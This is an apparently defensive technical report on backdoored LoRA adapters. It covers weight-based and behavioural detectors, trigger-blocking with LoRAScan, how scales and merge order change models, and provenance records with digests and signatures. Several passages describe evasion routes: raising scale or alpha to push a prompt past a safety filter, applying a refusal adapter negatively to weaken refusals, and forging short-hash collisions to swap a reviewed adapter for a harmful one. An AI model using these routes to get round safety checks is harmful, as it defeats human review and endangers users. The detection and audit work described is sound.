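In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a separate detector for each of three model families, on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. The detectors correctly classified all the test adapters, 50 clean and 50 backdoored in each family. This result seems at first to contradict the findings above, but it does not show that one detector works across models.

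The two studies also differ on which signs best indicate a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of an adapter's changes was a weak sign and that their concentration in a few directions was a better one. Lelle found roughly the reverse, probably because Lelle's adapters changed every layer of the model, while those in the other study's main test changed only one. There may be no single statistical sign common to all backdoors.

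Detectors can also fail on attacks unlike those they were trained on. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced the first detector to classify adapters by their weights, and reported that it worked on attacks and ranks not in its training data. When Chen and colleagues tried it on backdoored versions of four adapters, it caught none of them. LLMScan, which monitors a model's internal calculations, caught 22% to 89%, depending on the adapter, and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of clean ones.

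Bulut compared the two approaches more directly, using a language model as the reviewer and the small model Gemma 3 270M as the base. The reviewer first read a one-page summary of how training had changed the weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models with all their layers retrained and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. It flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters.

The reviewer did much better when it was shown which words the adapter had made more likely on six example tasks, flagging 41 of the 48 without being given the trigger. The backdoor had apparently changed the model's word probabilities on ordinary inputs, which a tester who looked only at the finished answers might have missed.

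Running the adapter is therefore the better main test. A weight statistic is still useful as a quick first check if the defender has calibrated it on clean adapters for the same base model and rank. Behavioural tests require someone to define a wrong answer, which is easy for a classifier that should catch injections but hard for a role-playing adapter.

Lyu and colleagues suggest a similar test for image adapters. It measures how closely the model associates phrases such as "car" and "cool car", with and without the adapter. A harmless adapter changes this association only slightly, while their backdoored adapter weakened it sharply. They give no false-positive rate, and the tester still has to include the trigger word.

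### Blocking suspicious prompts

A defender can monitor an adapter in use and reject individual prompts that seem to contain a trigger. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence of this kind that uses the adapter's A matrices, which turn the data for each token of a prompt into a short list of numbers. In backdoored adapters, a trigger tends to make these numbers unusually large at a few tokens.

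For each place in the model that it monitors, LoRAScan calculates a spike score:

s = M × log(1 + M/ā)

Here M is the largest activation at any token in the prompt, and ā is the average over all tokens. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens. If each has an activation of 2, the score is 2 × log 2, or about 1.4. If one token has an activation of 10 and the other nine have 1, the average falls slightly to 1.9, but the score rises to about 18.

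Before anyone uses the adapter, LoRAScan processes 40 harmless prompts and picks the 5% of places where the score varies least. It then rejects any prompt whose average score at those places, after adjustment to a common scale, is far above the normal range. The defender does not need to know the trigger or have examples of backdoored adapters.

Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan's check on 75 backdoored adapters for five language models. It rejected 98.5% of 12,475 prompts with triggers and wrongly rejected 3.4% of 12,475 without them. The rate of wrongful rejections ranged from 0.2% to 7.3%, depending on the model and the hidden behaviour. A filter that looks for odd words in the prompt caught 72% of the prompts with triggers and wrongly rejected 5.6% of those without. LoRAScan's check took about 30 milliseconds per prompt.

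At that average rate, someone who sends 100 harmless prompts a day would have three or four rejected. A service could make this less annoying by answering those prompts with the base model alone.

The method works only while the adapter is separate from the base model, since merging removes the A matrices it monitors. A service therefore has a reason to keep strangers' adapters unmerged, even though merged ones run faster. The test also covered only language models and attacks from an existing benchmark. An attacker who knew about the defence might do better against it.

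### From laboratory adapters to real ones

None of these studies reports a backdoored adapter that an attacker had published. The malicious repositories researchers have found on Hugging Face used pickles, Python files, chat templates or hidden programs, not harmful behaviour trained into the weights. This is only weak evidence that real adapters are safe. Lyu and colleagues point out that sharing sites generally have no procedure for finding LoRA backdoors, and a backdoor that nobody triggers leaves no victims to report it. Chen and colleagues report that about 89% of the adapters they surveyed either came without their training data or used public datasets, so users can seldom check what went into one.

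The experiments show that backdoors fit into ordinary adapter files, cost little to make and can leave normal performance almost intact. They provide less evidence about how much harm to expect. A success rate of 99.8% covers only prompts that contain the trigger, so it doesn't measure how many users would be affected. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, someone who sent 20 prompts a day would encounter it about once every 500 days. A trigger such as "high-quality" would appear far more often.

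The detection results are probably too optimistic. The clean adapters used in laboratory tests usually come from a few datasets and similar training settings, while those on public hubs differ in rank, quality and the layers they modify, and many are broken. As with pickle scanners, false alarms could far outnumber correct detections. If one adapter in 10,000 had a backdoor, a detector that caught every one but wrongly flagged 2% of clean adapters would raise about 200 false alarms for each real case. A hub could use such a detector to choose adapters for closer testing, but not to ban them automatically.

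### Testing the combination in use

Adapters that look harmless on their own can produce harmful behaviour when combined. A user or service should therefore test the exact combination it intends to run, including the base model and the scale of each adapter. If any of these changes, the earlier test no longer applies.

Lyu and colleagues found that combining up to four of their backdoored adapters weakened the backdoors but did not remove them. With object adapters, the attack worked 99.8% of the time with one adapter and 91.6% with four. With style adapters, success fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, and the normal pictures matched their prompts noticeably less well. They did not test mixtures of backdoored and harmless adapters, which are probably more common in practice.

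A large service cannot test every combination of adapters in advance. The commercial image service with 874 adapters would have 381,501 pairs and about 111 million sets of three, before counting different scales. It could offer only combinations it has tested, or test the popular ones and monitor the rest as people use them.

A useful test runs the same prompts through the base model alone and the full combination of base model and adapters, then compares the results. It should cover the advertised task, common words that users add to prompts and, for an agent, situations in which the model should not call any tools. Red Hat recommends including confidential-looking text to see whether the model tries to send it anywhere. A model can pass such a test and still have a backdoor, because the prompts may not have included the trigger. An agent that uses a stranger's adapter therefore still needs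 strict limits on what it can do.

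## How adapter scales and load order change the model

Two people who load the same adapter files onto the same base model may end up with different models. Each chooses how strongly to apply every adapter, and their programs may combine the adapters by different methods or in a different order.

### The formula for several adapters

When a program applies several LoRAs, each adds its own correction to the base model's matrix:

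W′ = W + Σ mᵢ(αᵢ/rᵢ)BᵢAᵢ

The sum has one term for each adapter i. The factor αᵢ/rᵢ comes with the adapter, and the user chooses the multiplier mᵢ, which programs label "strength", "weight" or "scale". Setting mᵢ to 1 applies the adapter as its maker trained it. The adapter scale is the product mᵢ × αᵢ/rᵢ.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes setting alpha to either the rank r or 2r as common practice. For an adapter with rank 16 and alpha 32, the stored factor is 32/16 = 2, so a multiplier of 0.8 gives a scale of 1.6. A loader that ignores alpha would apply the adapter at 0.8, half the intended strength, even though the user entered the same multiplier.

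Users can also apply the stored factor twice by mistake. vLLM's *LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation) Guide* describes an adapter for the video model MiniMax-H3 with rank 128, alpha 8 and a multiplier of 1.3. The intended scale is 1.3 × 8/128 = 0.08125. Someone who enters 0.08125 as the multiplier gets a scale of about 0.005, a sixteenth of what was intended, and the output is blurred.

Sometimes a program cannot find alpha. PEFT stores it in the configuration file, whereas ComfyUI looks for it in the weight file, according to a copy of ComfyUI's code on Hugging Face. The program then has to use a default value. vLLM uses 8 for this family of MiniMax-H3 adapters, while some other programs set alpha equal to the rank. For an adapter of rank 128, setting alpha equal to the rank makes the correction 16 times stronger than vLLM's default does.

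How much an adapter changes the model depends on both the scale and the sizes of the numbers in A and B. For example, doubling every number in B and halving alpha halves the scale but produces exactly the same model. A scale of 1 may therefore have a mild effect with one adapter but overwhelm the model with another.

### Rank-stabilised and per-layer scaling

Dividing α by r is meant to keep an adapter's strength roughly constant across ranks. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) argues that this overcorrects, so raising the rank makes little difference to how well the adapter learns. Its analysis of very high ranks shows that α/√r is essentially the only scaling that keeps training stable at any rank.

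PEFT divides alpha by the square root of the rank if the adapter's configuration sets `use_rslora` to true. An adapter with rank 16 and alpha 32 then has a scaling factor of 32/4 = 8 instead of 32/16 = 2. A loader that does not support the setting applies this adapter at a quarter of its proper strength, and a rank-64 adapter at an eighth.

A configuration can also set rank and alpha for individual layers. Hugging Face's PEFT documentation describes two optional entries, `rank_pattern` and `alpha_pattern`, that override the main values for any layer whose name matches a pattern. A pattern may match more layers than its author expects. For example, `module.foo` also matches `module.module.foo`. Someone who reads only the main alpha could miss a layer whose alpha is a hundred times higher.

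### Separate and changing scales

An image generator has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and a larger network that produces the picture. A LoRA may change both, and users can often set a separate multiplier for each change. In ComfyUI's *LoraLoader*, `strength_clip` scales the change to the text encoder and `strength_model` scales the change to the larger network. Both accept values from −100 to 100, although people normally use 0 to 1. Stable-Diffusion-WebUI lets users type both numbers into the prompt, after the adapter's name.

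The multiplier can also change during image generation. In a 30-step example from the Diffusers documentation, the multiplier for a character adapter falls from 1.5 to 0.7 over the first 20 steps and stays at 0.2 for the last ten, so that the adapter shapes the character without affecting the rest of the picture too much. A constant multiplier of 0.8, the average over all 30 steps, would not generally produce the same picture. The Stable-Diffusion-WebUI extension *sd-webui-loractl* also allows different strengths for the first version of an image and the pass that enlarges it.

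Language models can also vary the mixture of adapters from one token to the next. PEFT supports Arrow, a method that compares each token with every available adapter and applies the most relevant ones, weighted by how well they match. A reviewer who tries a few prompts may therefore never see a particular adapter take effect.

### Why order usually does not matter

Ordinary LoRAs only add to the base weights. If D₁ and D₂ are the scaled corrections from two adapters, then

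(W + D₁) + D₂ = (W + D₂) + D₁

Each correction depends only on its own adapter's matrices and scale, not on what the program has already added. So in exact arithmetic, load order has no effect on the model, however many adapters there are.

The order of the settings still matters if a program takes the adapters and their multipliers as two separate lists, as Diffusers does in calls such as `set_adapters(["ikea", "feng"], adapter_weights=[0.7, 0.8])`. Reversing both lists changes nothing, but reversing only one gives each adapter the other's multiplier.

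### Rounding

Computers store weights with limited precision, so they round the result of a merge. In float16, a 16-bit format, neighbouring values are about 0.001 apart just above 1 and about 0.0005 apart just above 0.5. If a base weight is 1 and two adapters change it by +0.0004 and −0.5, the exact result is 0.5004.

| Order of merging | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|
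| +0.0004, then −0.5 | 1.0004, which rounds to 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5, then +0.0004 | 0.5 | 0.5004, which rounds to about 0.5005 |

In the first order, the small change disappears because it is less than half the gap between neighbouring values. A change as large as −0.5 would be unusual in a real LoRA, but smaller changes cause the same kind of error. A program can nearly always avoid this error by adding all the changes in 32-bit arithmetic and rounding once at the end. ComfyUI's code applies adapters in list order and uses 32-bit numbers for intermediate results by default.

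Removing a merged adapter can introduce another error. If a program adds 0.0004 to a float16 weight of 1 during a merge, the result rounds back to 1. If it later subtracts 0.0004 to undo the merge, the result is 0.9996, which rounds to about 0.9995. A program can prevent this by keeping the original weights or reloading them. According to vLLM's guide, removing a merged adapter restores the exact base weights.

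Even with unmerged adapters, a model may give different results on different machines. OpenVINO's *Multi LoRA Image Generation* includes a warning message that numerical results may differ slightly when a computer performs the same calculations in another order. These differences are usually too small to notice. But if a language model rates two possible next words almost equally, a tiny difference can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

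### Merging into quantised weights

Quantised models store each weight in perhaps four or eight bits to save memory, so the permitted values are much further apart than in an unquantised model. Suppose they are 0.1 apart, a weight is 0.3, and two adapters each add 0.04. Merging the adapters one at a time gives 0.34, which rounds back to 0.3 each time, so both changes are lost. Merging their sum, 0.08, gives 0.38, which rounds to 0.4.

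With evenly spaced values, the result here depends on whether the program rounds once or twice, but not on the order of the two merges. The order can also matter in the many quantised formats that have unevenly spaced values or recalculate the spacing after each merge.

The simplest solution is to leave the adapter unmerged so its correction keeps its own precision. Another is to merge it into the full-precision model and quantise the result once. vLLM's general merging option accepts only unquantised weights.

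Software for quantised models may also contain ordinary bugs. In *LORAs with int8*, Gandhalin reported that only the last LoRA took effect when they chained several with a loader for 8-bit models. This is one user's unconfirmed report, but anyone can check for the bug by setting the earlier adapters to zero and seeing whether the output changes.

### Adapters that multiply, rescale or replace

Some adapters do more than add. Orthogonal fine-tuning, for example, multiplies the base matrix by a rotation matrix R. If a program applies an additive correction D first and the rotation second, the result is

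R(W + D) = RW + RD

Load order can change the model when one adapter adds a matrix D to the weights W and another multiplies the weights by a rotation R. Adding D first gives R(W + D), while rotating first gives RW + D. The two results differ unless the rotation leaves D unchanged. With ordinary numbers in place of matrices, R = 2, W = 3 and D = 1 give 8 in the first order and 7 in the second.

DoRA, or weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, is a variant of LoRA that stores a length for each group of weights in addition to the usual A and B. After adding the low-rank correction, it rescales each group to the stored length. For example, a group of two weights, 3 and 4, has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Suppose an ordinary LoRA adds 3 and 4 to these weights, and a DoRA adapter has a stored length of 5 and no other correction.

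- If the program applies the LoRA first, the weights become 6 and 8, with a length of 10. DoRA then shrinks them back to 3 and 4, which cancels the LoRA completely.
- If it applies DoRA first, the weights stay at 3 and 4, and the LoRA then raises them to 6 and 8.

The order stops mattering if the program always calculates DoRA's change from the original base weights and adds it like any other correction.

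Programs have also applied multipliers to DoRA differently. *Use DoRA as diff to standardize with sdwebui*, a proposed change to ComfyUI, reported that Stable-Diffusion-WebUI treated DoRA as a difference to add, while ComfyUI modified the weights directly. In ComfyUI, setting the strength to zero still altered the picture, although users would reasonably expect zero to turn an adapter off.

In the copy of ComfyUI's code on Hugging Face, an adapter file can also contain an entry that replaces a weight tensor. Replacement erases the changes that earlier adapters made to that tensor, and later adapters add to the new values. It also ignores the multiplier, so a user who applies a stranger's adapter at 0.1 as a precaution would still get the whole replacement. A strict check of tensor names keeps such entries out, but for these files it also has to allow alpha values.

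Some training methods change the base model. PiSSA moves part of each base matrix into the adapter before training and leaves a reduced matrix behind, so the finished adapter gives the wrong result on the original base model. PEFT can convert it to a standard LoRA by subtracting the adapter's starting values, and the additive formula then applies.

### When one adapter takes another's name

Programs usually track loaded adapters by name, so two adapters with the same name can be confused. PEFT always uses the file name `adapter_model.safetensors`, so copying a second adapter into the same folder overwrites the first, and settings that refer to that file will then load the second.

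Diffusers has a feature called hotswapping, which replaces a loaded adapter's weights with new ones to save memory and time. In the documentation's example, the program loads an adapter for drawings in the style of IKEA instructions and names it "ikea". It then swaps in an adapter for the style of the artist Feng Zikai, still under the name "ikea". A log that lists only the names of active adapters would not show this change.

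Load order matters for hotswapping even though the adapters are never active together. Each later adapter can change only layers that the first one changed, so Diffusers recommends starting with the adapter that changes the most layers.

A hosted service should give adapters its own internal names instead of using the names customers choose. Otherwise, a customer who uploads an adapter called "support-bot" might replace another customer's adapter of the same name.

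### How PEFT, Diffusers and ComfyUI combine adapters

The three programs offer similar controls but use them differently.

| | PEFT | Diffusers | ComfyUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the multiplier | One weight per adapter when creating a combination | One weight per adapter, and an overall scale | One strength for the image network and one for the text encoder |
| Combining adapters | A new adapter, made by a method the user chooses | A weighted sum of the active adapters | A chain of loaders, applied in order |
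| Merging into the base model | `merge_adapter` or `merge_and_unload` | `fuse_lora` | Writes the changes into the weights, with a bypass mode that leaves them alone |

Loading an adapter does not always make it active. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, which works with PEFT, calling `set_adapter` turns on one adapter and disables the others, though Hugging Face notes that they remain in memory. In ComfyUI, every loader in the chain contributes unless the user sets its strength to zero. In Stable-Diffusion-WebUI, a batch of different prompts uses only the LoRA named in the first prompt, according to a revision of its wiki, *add PR reference for other Lora types*. The other images may therefore come from an adapter that is not named in their own prompts.

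In Diffusers, a user can set an adapter's weight to 0.7 and the overall scale to 0.5, which together give a multiplier of 0.35. Calling `fuse_lora` writes the adapter's corrections into the base weights at their current strength, and changing the overall scale afterwards has no effect. Someone who then sets the scale to zero to see the base model will still be using the adapter. Diffusers can undo the merge only if it involved a single adapter. Otherwise, the user has to reload the model.

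PEFT's `add_weighted_adapter` offers the most choice. Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods* explains the main methods:

- **`cat`** joins the matrices so that the result behaves as if all the adapters were active with their chosen weights. It matches the additive formula, but the ranks add up, so combining many adapters takes a lot of memory.
- **`svd`**, the default, adds the full corrections and then finds a low-rank approximation. Two adapters of rank 16 can have a sum of rank 32, but PEFT keeps only rank 16 unless the user asks for more, so it may discard part of the sum.
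- **`linear`** adds the A matrices together and the B matrices together, and only then multiplies them.

The last method, `linear`, combines the adapters' B matrices and A matrices separately before multiplying them, so the result is not an ordinary sum of their corrections. Suppose that each matrix is a single number and every weight and stored factor is 1. If the first adapter has B = 2 and A = 1, and the second has B = 1 and A = 3, their corrections are 2 and 3, for a sum of 5. The `linear` method instead calculates (2 + 1) × (1 + 3) = 12. The extra 7 comes from multiplying each adapter's B by the other's A, a correction that neither adapter contains.

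PEFT also supports TIES and DARE. Hugging Face's *Model merging* explains that TIES removes the smallest values and resolves conflicts where adapters push a weight in opposite directions. DARE removes values at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Two people who run DARE on the same files with the same settings will generally get different adapters unless they also use the same random seed.

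Hugging Face's advice on choosing a method is based on sample answers and images. In one example, combining an adapter for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, with one for mental-health advice produced short, concrete advice in Hinglish, which neither adapter produced alone. The guides for PEFT, Diffusers and ComfyUI give no measurements of how much load order alone changes the output. The arithmetic suggests that rounding effects are usually small, but that replacing a tensor or rescaling with DoRA can remove another adapter's effect.

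### What a review at one scale leaves out

An adapter's correction to the weights grows in proportion to its scale, but the model's behaviour can change abruptly. For example, a filter might give each prompt an "attack" score and a "harmless" score and choose the higher. Suppose a malicious prompt scores 3.0 for "attack" and 2.0 for "harmless", and an adapter raises the "harmless" score by 0.8 times its scale. At a scale of 1, the "harmless" score is 2.8 and the filter still catches the prompt. At 1.3, the score is 3.04 and the prompt gets through. Real models are not this regular, so a reviewer cannot easily predict the scale at which such a change will occur.

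The same arithmetic applies to combined adapters. Two adapters that each raise the score by 0.6 would both pass if reviewed separately, but together they raise it to 3.2.

Negative multipliers need separate tests. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* recommends negative weights to make a model unlearn a skill. A user could therefore take an adapter that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, apply it at −1, and perhaps weaken the refusals the base model already had. PEFT and ComfyUI both accept negative values. A hosted service should allow only the range of multipliers it has tested, including at several points between the two ends.

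A customer who supplies alpha can get around a limit on the multiplier. With a maximum multiplier of 2, an adapter of rank 16 with an alpha of 1,000 can reach a scale of 125. The service should calculate the scale itself for each layer, taking into account any rank-stabilised or per-layer settings. Large numbers in B have the same effect as a large alpha, so the service should also compare the size of each complete correction with that of the base matrix and examine any adapter whose corrections are unusually large.

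Some LoRAs change the model's bias terms, which are constants added to a layer's output, and PEFT warns that turning these adapters off does not restore the base model's behaviour. A tester who compares the model with such an adapter on and off would therefore be comparing two altered models. Loading a fresh copy of the base model avoids this problem, as well as any errors left over from earlier merges.

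Reviewers should test adapters with the same program, numeric format and merging method as the service that will run them. If the service merges the adapters in advance, reviewers should test the merged file. Repeating a merge that uses a random method such as DARE after the review could produce untested weights.

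## Recording digests, scales and order

A safety test applies only to the combination someone tested, so a service has to know later exactly which files and settings produced an output. A reliable record identifies each file by its digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes, and includes the settings that determine how the files combine. Names alone can't reliably identify an adapter. In an example for Diffusers 0.38, Hugging Face loads one by giving its repository, the file name `pytorch_lora_weights.safetensors` and a user-chosen label, "cinematic". The repository's owner can replace the file, many other adapters use the same file name, and the user can give that label to any adapter.

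### What a digest proves

SHA-256, the usual hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, which programs write as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single bit of the file produces a very different digest.

According to Kelsey and Schneier's *Second Preimages on n-bit Hash Functions for Much Less than 2^n Work*, finding a second file with the same digest as a given one should take about 2^n attempts for a good n-bit hash function, and finding any two files with the same digest should take about 2^(n/2). For SHA-256, these numbers are 2^256 and 2^128. The paper describes a faster way to match the digest of a very long file, but for SHA-256 it is still far beyond any computer. Two files with the same full SHA-256 digest are therefore, for all practical purposes, identical.

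Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a stored digest can show that a file's bytes have not changed, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes". A digest does not show that a file is safe, because a malicious file has one too, or who made the file, because anyone can compute one.

Hugging Face displays the full SHA-256 digest of large files, for example on the page for Warlord-K's *SSD-1B-modelspec.safetensors*, a 4.47 GB model. Comparing a download's digest with that value can detect a damaged transfer or an altered copy from another site. This check doesn't protect against a malicious repository owner, because Hugging Face computes the digest from whatever file the owner uploads.

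Digests are most useful for linking a file to existing information about it, such as a test result or a malware report. A mismatch is less informative, because re-saving an adapter with a different header changes its digest but not its behaviour. A list of banned digests therefore catches only exact copies.

### Shortened digests

Many programs show only the first few digits of a digest. If there are N possible values, the chance that at least two of n different files share one is approximately

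p ≈ 1 − e^(−n²/2N)

This chance reaches one half when n is about 1.18 × √N, which is much smaller than N because any two files can match.

| Hexadecimal digits | Possible values | Files for an even chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 billion | 77,000 |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 1.2 million |
| 12 | 281 trillion | 20 million |
| 64 | 1.2 × 10^77 | 4 × 10^38 |

CivitAI had 221,304 adapters in January 2025. With 8-digit hashes, about six pairs would match by accident. With 10 digits, the chance of any match would be about 2%.

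Deliberate matches are a greater danger. An attacker who makes both files needs only about a million attempts to produce a harmless adapter and a harmful one whose digests share the same first 10 digits. The attacker could then submit the harmless one for review and distribute the other. Matching an adapter that somebody else made would take about a trillion attempts, which is still feasible. *Colliding Secure Hashes* reports a search on a desktop computer that found two inputs whose SHA-256 digests matched in 96 bits, equivalent to 24 hexadecimal digits.

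An older 8-digit hash for image adapters was even weaker. It covered only 65,536 bytes, starting about a megabyte into the file, so adapters that differed only outside that range had the same hash. All files smaller than a megabyte also had the same hash as each other, because the program hashed none of their data.

Civitai's *Model versions*, the documentation for the site's lookup service, lists hashes of 8, 10 and 12 digits for a single file, along with the full SHA-256. A user can look up one file by any of these, but looking up many files at once requires all 64 digits of the SHA-256. Short hashes are convenient labels for people, but a program that decides what to load should always compare the full digest.

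### Whole-file digests and tensor digests

A program can hash the whole file or only the tensors. According to Müller's *Model hashes*, Stability AI publishes both digests for its SDXL 1.0 image models. For the base model, the whole-file digest begins `31e35c80` and the tensor digest begins `d7a9105a`. Editing only the notes in the header changes the whole-file digest but not the tensor digest, so tensor digests are useful for finding copies of the same weights.

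Tensor digests can also miss important changes. The simplest method for safetensors skips the header and hashes the remaining bytes, but the header determines what those bytes mean. In the 72-byte file described earlier, the last eight bytes hold the numbers 1.0 and 2.0. Changing the number type in the header from `F32` to `I32`, a 32-bit whole number, doesn't change those bytes, but a reader then interprets them as 1,065,353,216 and 1,073,741,824. The two files have the same tensor digest but different weights. Swapping the names of two tensors with the same shape can also change the model without changing the digest.

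Stable-Diffusion-WebUI uses this header-skipping method for safetensors adapters. AUTOMATIC's *calculate hashes for Lora* made the program write each adapter's name and the first 12 digits of its hash into image metadata. If the adapter's header already contains a hash, the program uses that value without checking it, so an adapter's maker could copy in another adapter's hash. The program also uses these hashes to choose among local adapters when a user pastes in settings from someone else's image, so a false value could make it load the wrong one.

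Stored digests can go out of date too. AUTOMATIC's *change hash to sha256*, an earlier change to the same program, recalculates a model's digest only if the file's modification time is later than the stored one. If a user replaces the file with one that has an older modification time, the program keeps showing the old digest.

Programs use different methods, so one adapter can have several labels. dgenerate, another image program, writes metadata in the style of Stable-Diffusion-WebUI but uses 10 digits from the whole-file digest. For GGUF files, *llama-gguf-hash* can hash each tensor separately and compare the results with a saved list. Its default, a fast 64-bit hash, is suitable for finding accidental differences, but detecting deliberate changes calls for SHA-256.

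A PEFT adapter stores alpha in `adapter_config.json`, so a digest of the entire weight file does not reflect a change to alpha. A record therefore needs the full SHA-256 of both files. A tensor digest can also help find related copies, but the decision to load a file should not depend on it.

### Signatures and transparency logs

A digital signature connects a digest to a key. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Signatures are useful even when an adapter's maker is anonymous, because they can show that a new adapter comes from the same person as earlier ones.

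Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing models, developed at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing program works as follows:

1. It computes a digest of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the digests in a manifest. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, each entry also gives the file's path.
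3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.

A signature of this kind covers both an adapter's weights and its configuration, so verification fails if alpha is changed. It does not cover the multiplier a user chooses later or the other adapters they load.

The signer can use an ordinary key or certificate, but keeping a private key safe for years is difficult. With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the signer instead logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a temporary key to that account. A public transparency log records the signature, and the signer can then discard the key.

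A transparency log is a list that its operator can only add to. The log repeatedly combines the entries' hashes in pairs until one hash represents the whole list. Changing or removing an old entry would change that hash. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes. People can also search the log for signatures made in their name without their knowledge.

The verifier has to specify whose signature to expect. In the commands from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user supplies the expected identity and the identity provider. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a malicious adapter with their own account and it would pass verification.

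A stolen account causes a harder problem because, as Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, a registry that signs everything it receives gives a malicious release uploaded with a stolen token the same signature as a genuine one. A provenance attestation, a signed statement about how and where a file was built, can reveal more. *Signing ML Artifacts*, from the Coalition for Secure AI, describes support for such attestations in the OpenSSF signing library as a future aim.

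Signing software can also have flaws. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a Sigstore flaw that let an attacker turn a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

Recent news also raises doubts about how long existing signatures will remain trustworthy. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name any algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum cryptography standards, which should also resist quantum computers.

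*OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Mozilla understands the advance to affect at least one widely used public-key system. Signatures depend on such systems. In March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authority keys that use the ECDSA P-256 signature algorithm, though Google has not linked this to the discoveries. Sigstore's tools commonly use the same algorithm. Replacing it may take time, since *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that post-quantum signatures lag behind post-quantum key exchange.

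Digests are probably safer than signatures against quantum computers. SHA-256 is not a public-key system, and one of the post-quantum signature standards includes it among the hash functions it relies on. A service should therefore keep its own protected log of full digests and record which algorithm made each signature, so that it can sign the records again later.

### Hashing the bytes that the program parses

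Another time-of-check to time-of-use gap arises when a program opens a file to compute its digest and then passes the file's path to a library, which opens it again. The library can then load a different file from the one the program checked, even if the check itself was correct.

The solution is to read the bytes once and use the same copy for both steps:

```python
with open(path, "rb") as f:
    data = f.read(MAX_BYTES + 1)
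if len(data) > MAX_BYTES:
    raise ValueError("Adapter file is too large")
if hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() != expected_digest:
    raise ValueError("Adapter does not match the record")
tensors = safetensors.torch.load(data)
```

The last line parses the bytes already in memory and does not read the file from disk again. This works well for adapters because they are small. For a base model of many gigabytes, a service can copy the file to storage that customers and model processes cannot change, then hash and load that copy.

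### A sample record for one image

The record below describes an image made with SDXL and two invented adapters. The base model's digest is the real one Stability AI publishes. Text in angle brackets stands for values a real record would give in full.

```json
{
  "output_sha256": "<64 digits>",
  "base_model": {
    "source": "stabilityai/stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0",
    "revision": "<full commit hash>",
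    "sha256": "31e35c80fc4829d14f90153f4c74cd59c90b779f6afe05a74cd6120b893f7e5b"
  },
  "adapters": [
    {
      "source": "example/ink-drawing",
      "revision": "<full commit hash>",
      "format": "safetensors",
      "weights_sha256": "<64 digits>",
      "config_sha256": "<64 digits>",
      "multiplier": {"image_network": 0.8, "text_encoder": 0.5},
      "effective_scale": {"image_network": 1.6, "text_encoder": 1.0}
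    },
    {
      "source": "example/soft-light",
      "revision": "<full commit hash>",
      "format": "safetensors",
      "weights_sha256": "<64 digits>",
      "config_sha256": "<64 digits>",
      "multiplier": {"image_network": 0.7},
      "effective_scale": {"image_network": 0.7}
    }
  ],
  "combination": {
    "method": "weighted sum",
    "merged_into_base": false,
    "precision": "float16"
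  },
  "software": {
    "diffusers": "0.38.0", "peft": "0.20.0",
    "torch": "2.10.0", "safetensors": "0.8.0"
  },
  "generation": {
    "prompt": "a lighthouse at dusk",
    "seed": 12345, "steps": 30, "sampler": "<name and settings>"
  }
}
```

The first adapter has a stored factor (α/r) of 2, so its effective scales are twice its multipliers. Recording both the multipliers and the effective scales helps readers detect a loader that ignores alpha or applies it twice. JSON lists keep their order, so the list of adapters also records the load order.

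Some fields in the sample are already common. The table labels a field "inferred" if it follows from how programs combine adapters but is not part of any common standard.

| Field | Why the record needs it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Full digests of the base model and adapters | To identify the exact files | Established |
| Source and revision | To find the files again | Established |
| File format | To choose the right reader and refuse others | Established |
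| Configuration digest | To detect a change in alpha | Established for signed folders |
| Multipliers, prompt and seed | To repeat the generation | Established in image programs |
| Library versions | To reproduce the software's behaviour | Established in software inventories |
| Effective scale for each component | To detect loaders that interpret alpha differently | Inferred |
| Explicit load order | To rebuild combinations in which order matters | Inferred |
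| Combination method and precision | To repeat the same arithmetic and rounding | Inferred |

The record must include the adapter's source because the digest alone may not be enough to find the file. In a June 2025 forum answer, *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*, Triskel Data Deterministic AI explained that Hugging Face had no public way to search for a file by its SHA-256. The owner may also delete the repository, so a service that needs to rebuild old outputs should keep its own copy of each adapter.

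The record needs more detail in less typical cases. If the adapter's configuration sets different scales for different layers, the record should list them. If a scale changes during generation, the record should contain the whole schedule. For a combination method that uses randomness, such as DARE, the record needs that method's seed as well as the image seed.

### Verifying a record before loading

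A loader can use the record as a set of requirements:

1. It verifies the record's signature, or fetches the record from the service's own protected log, and rejects any field it does not recognise.
2. It finds the base model and adapters by digest, and reads and hashes each file as described above.
3. It parses the configuration from the bytes it has just hashed, calculates each effective scale and compares the results with the record.
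4. It applies the adapters in the listed order, with the recorded method and precision.
5. It confirms that the active adapters and scales match the record before accepting any prompts.

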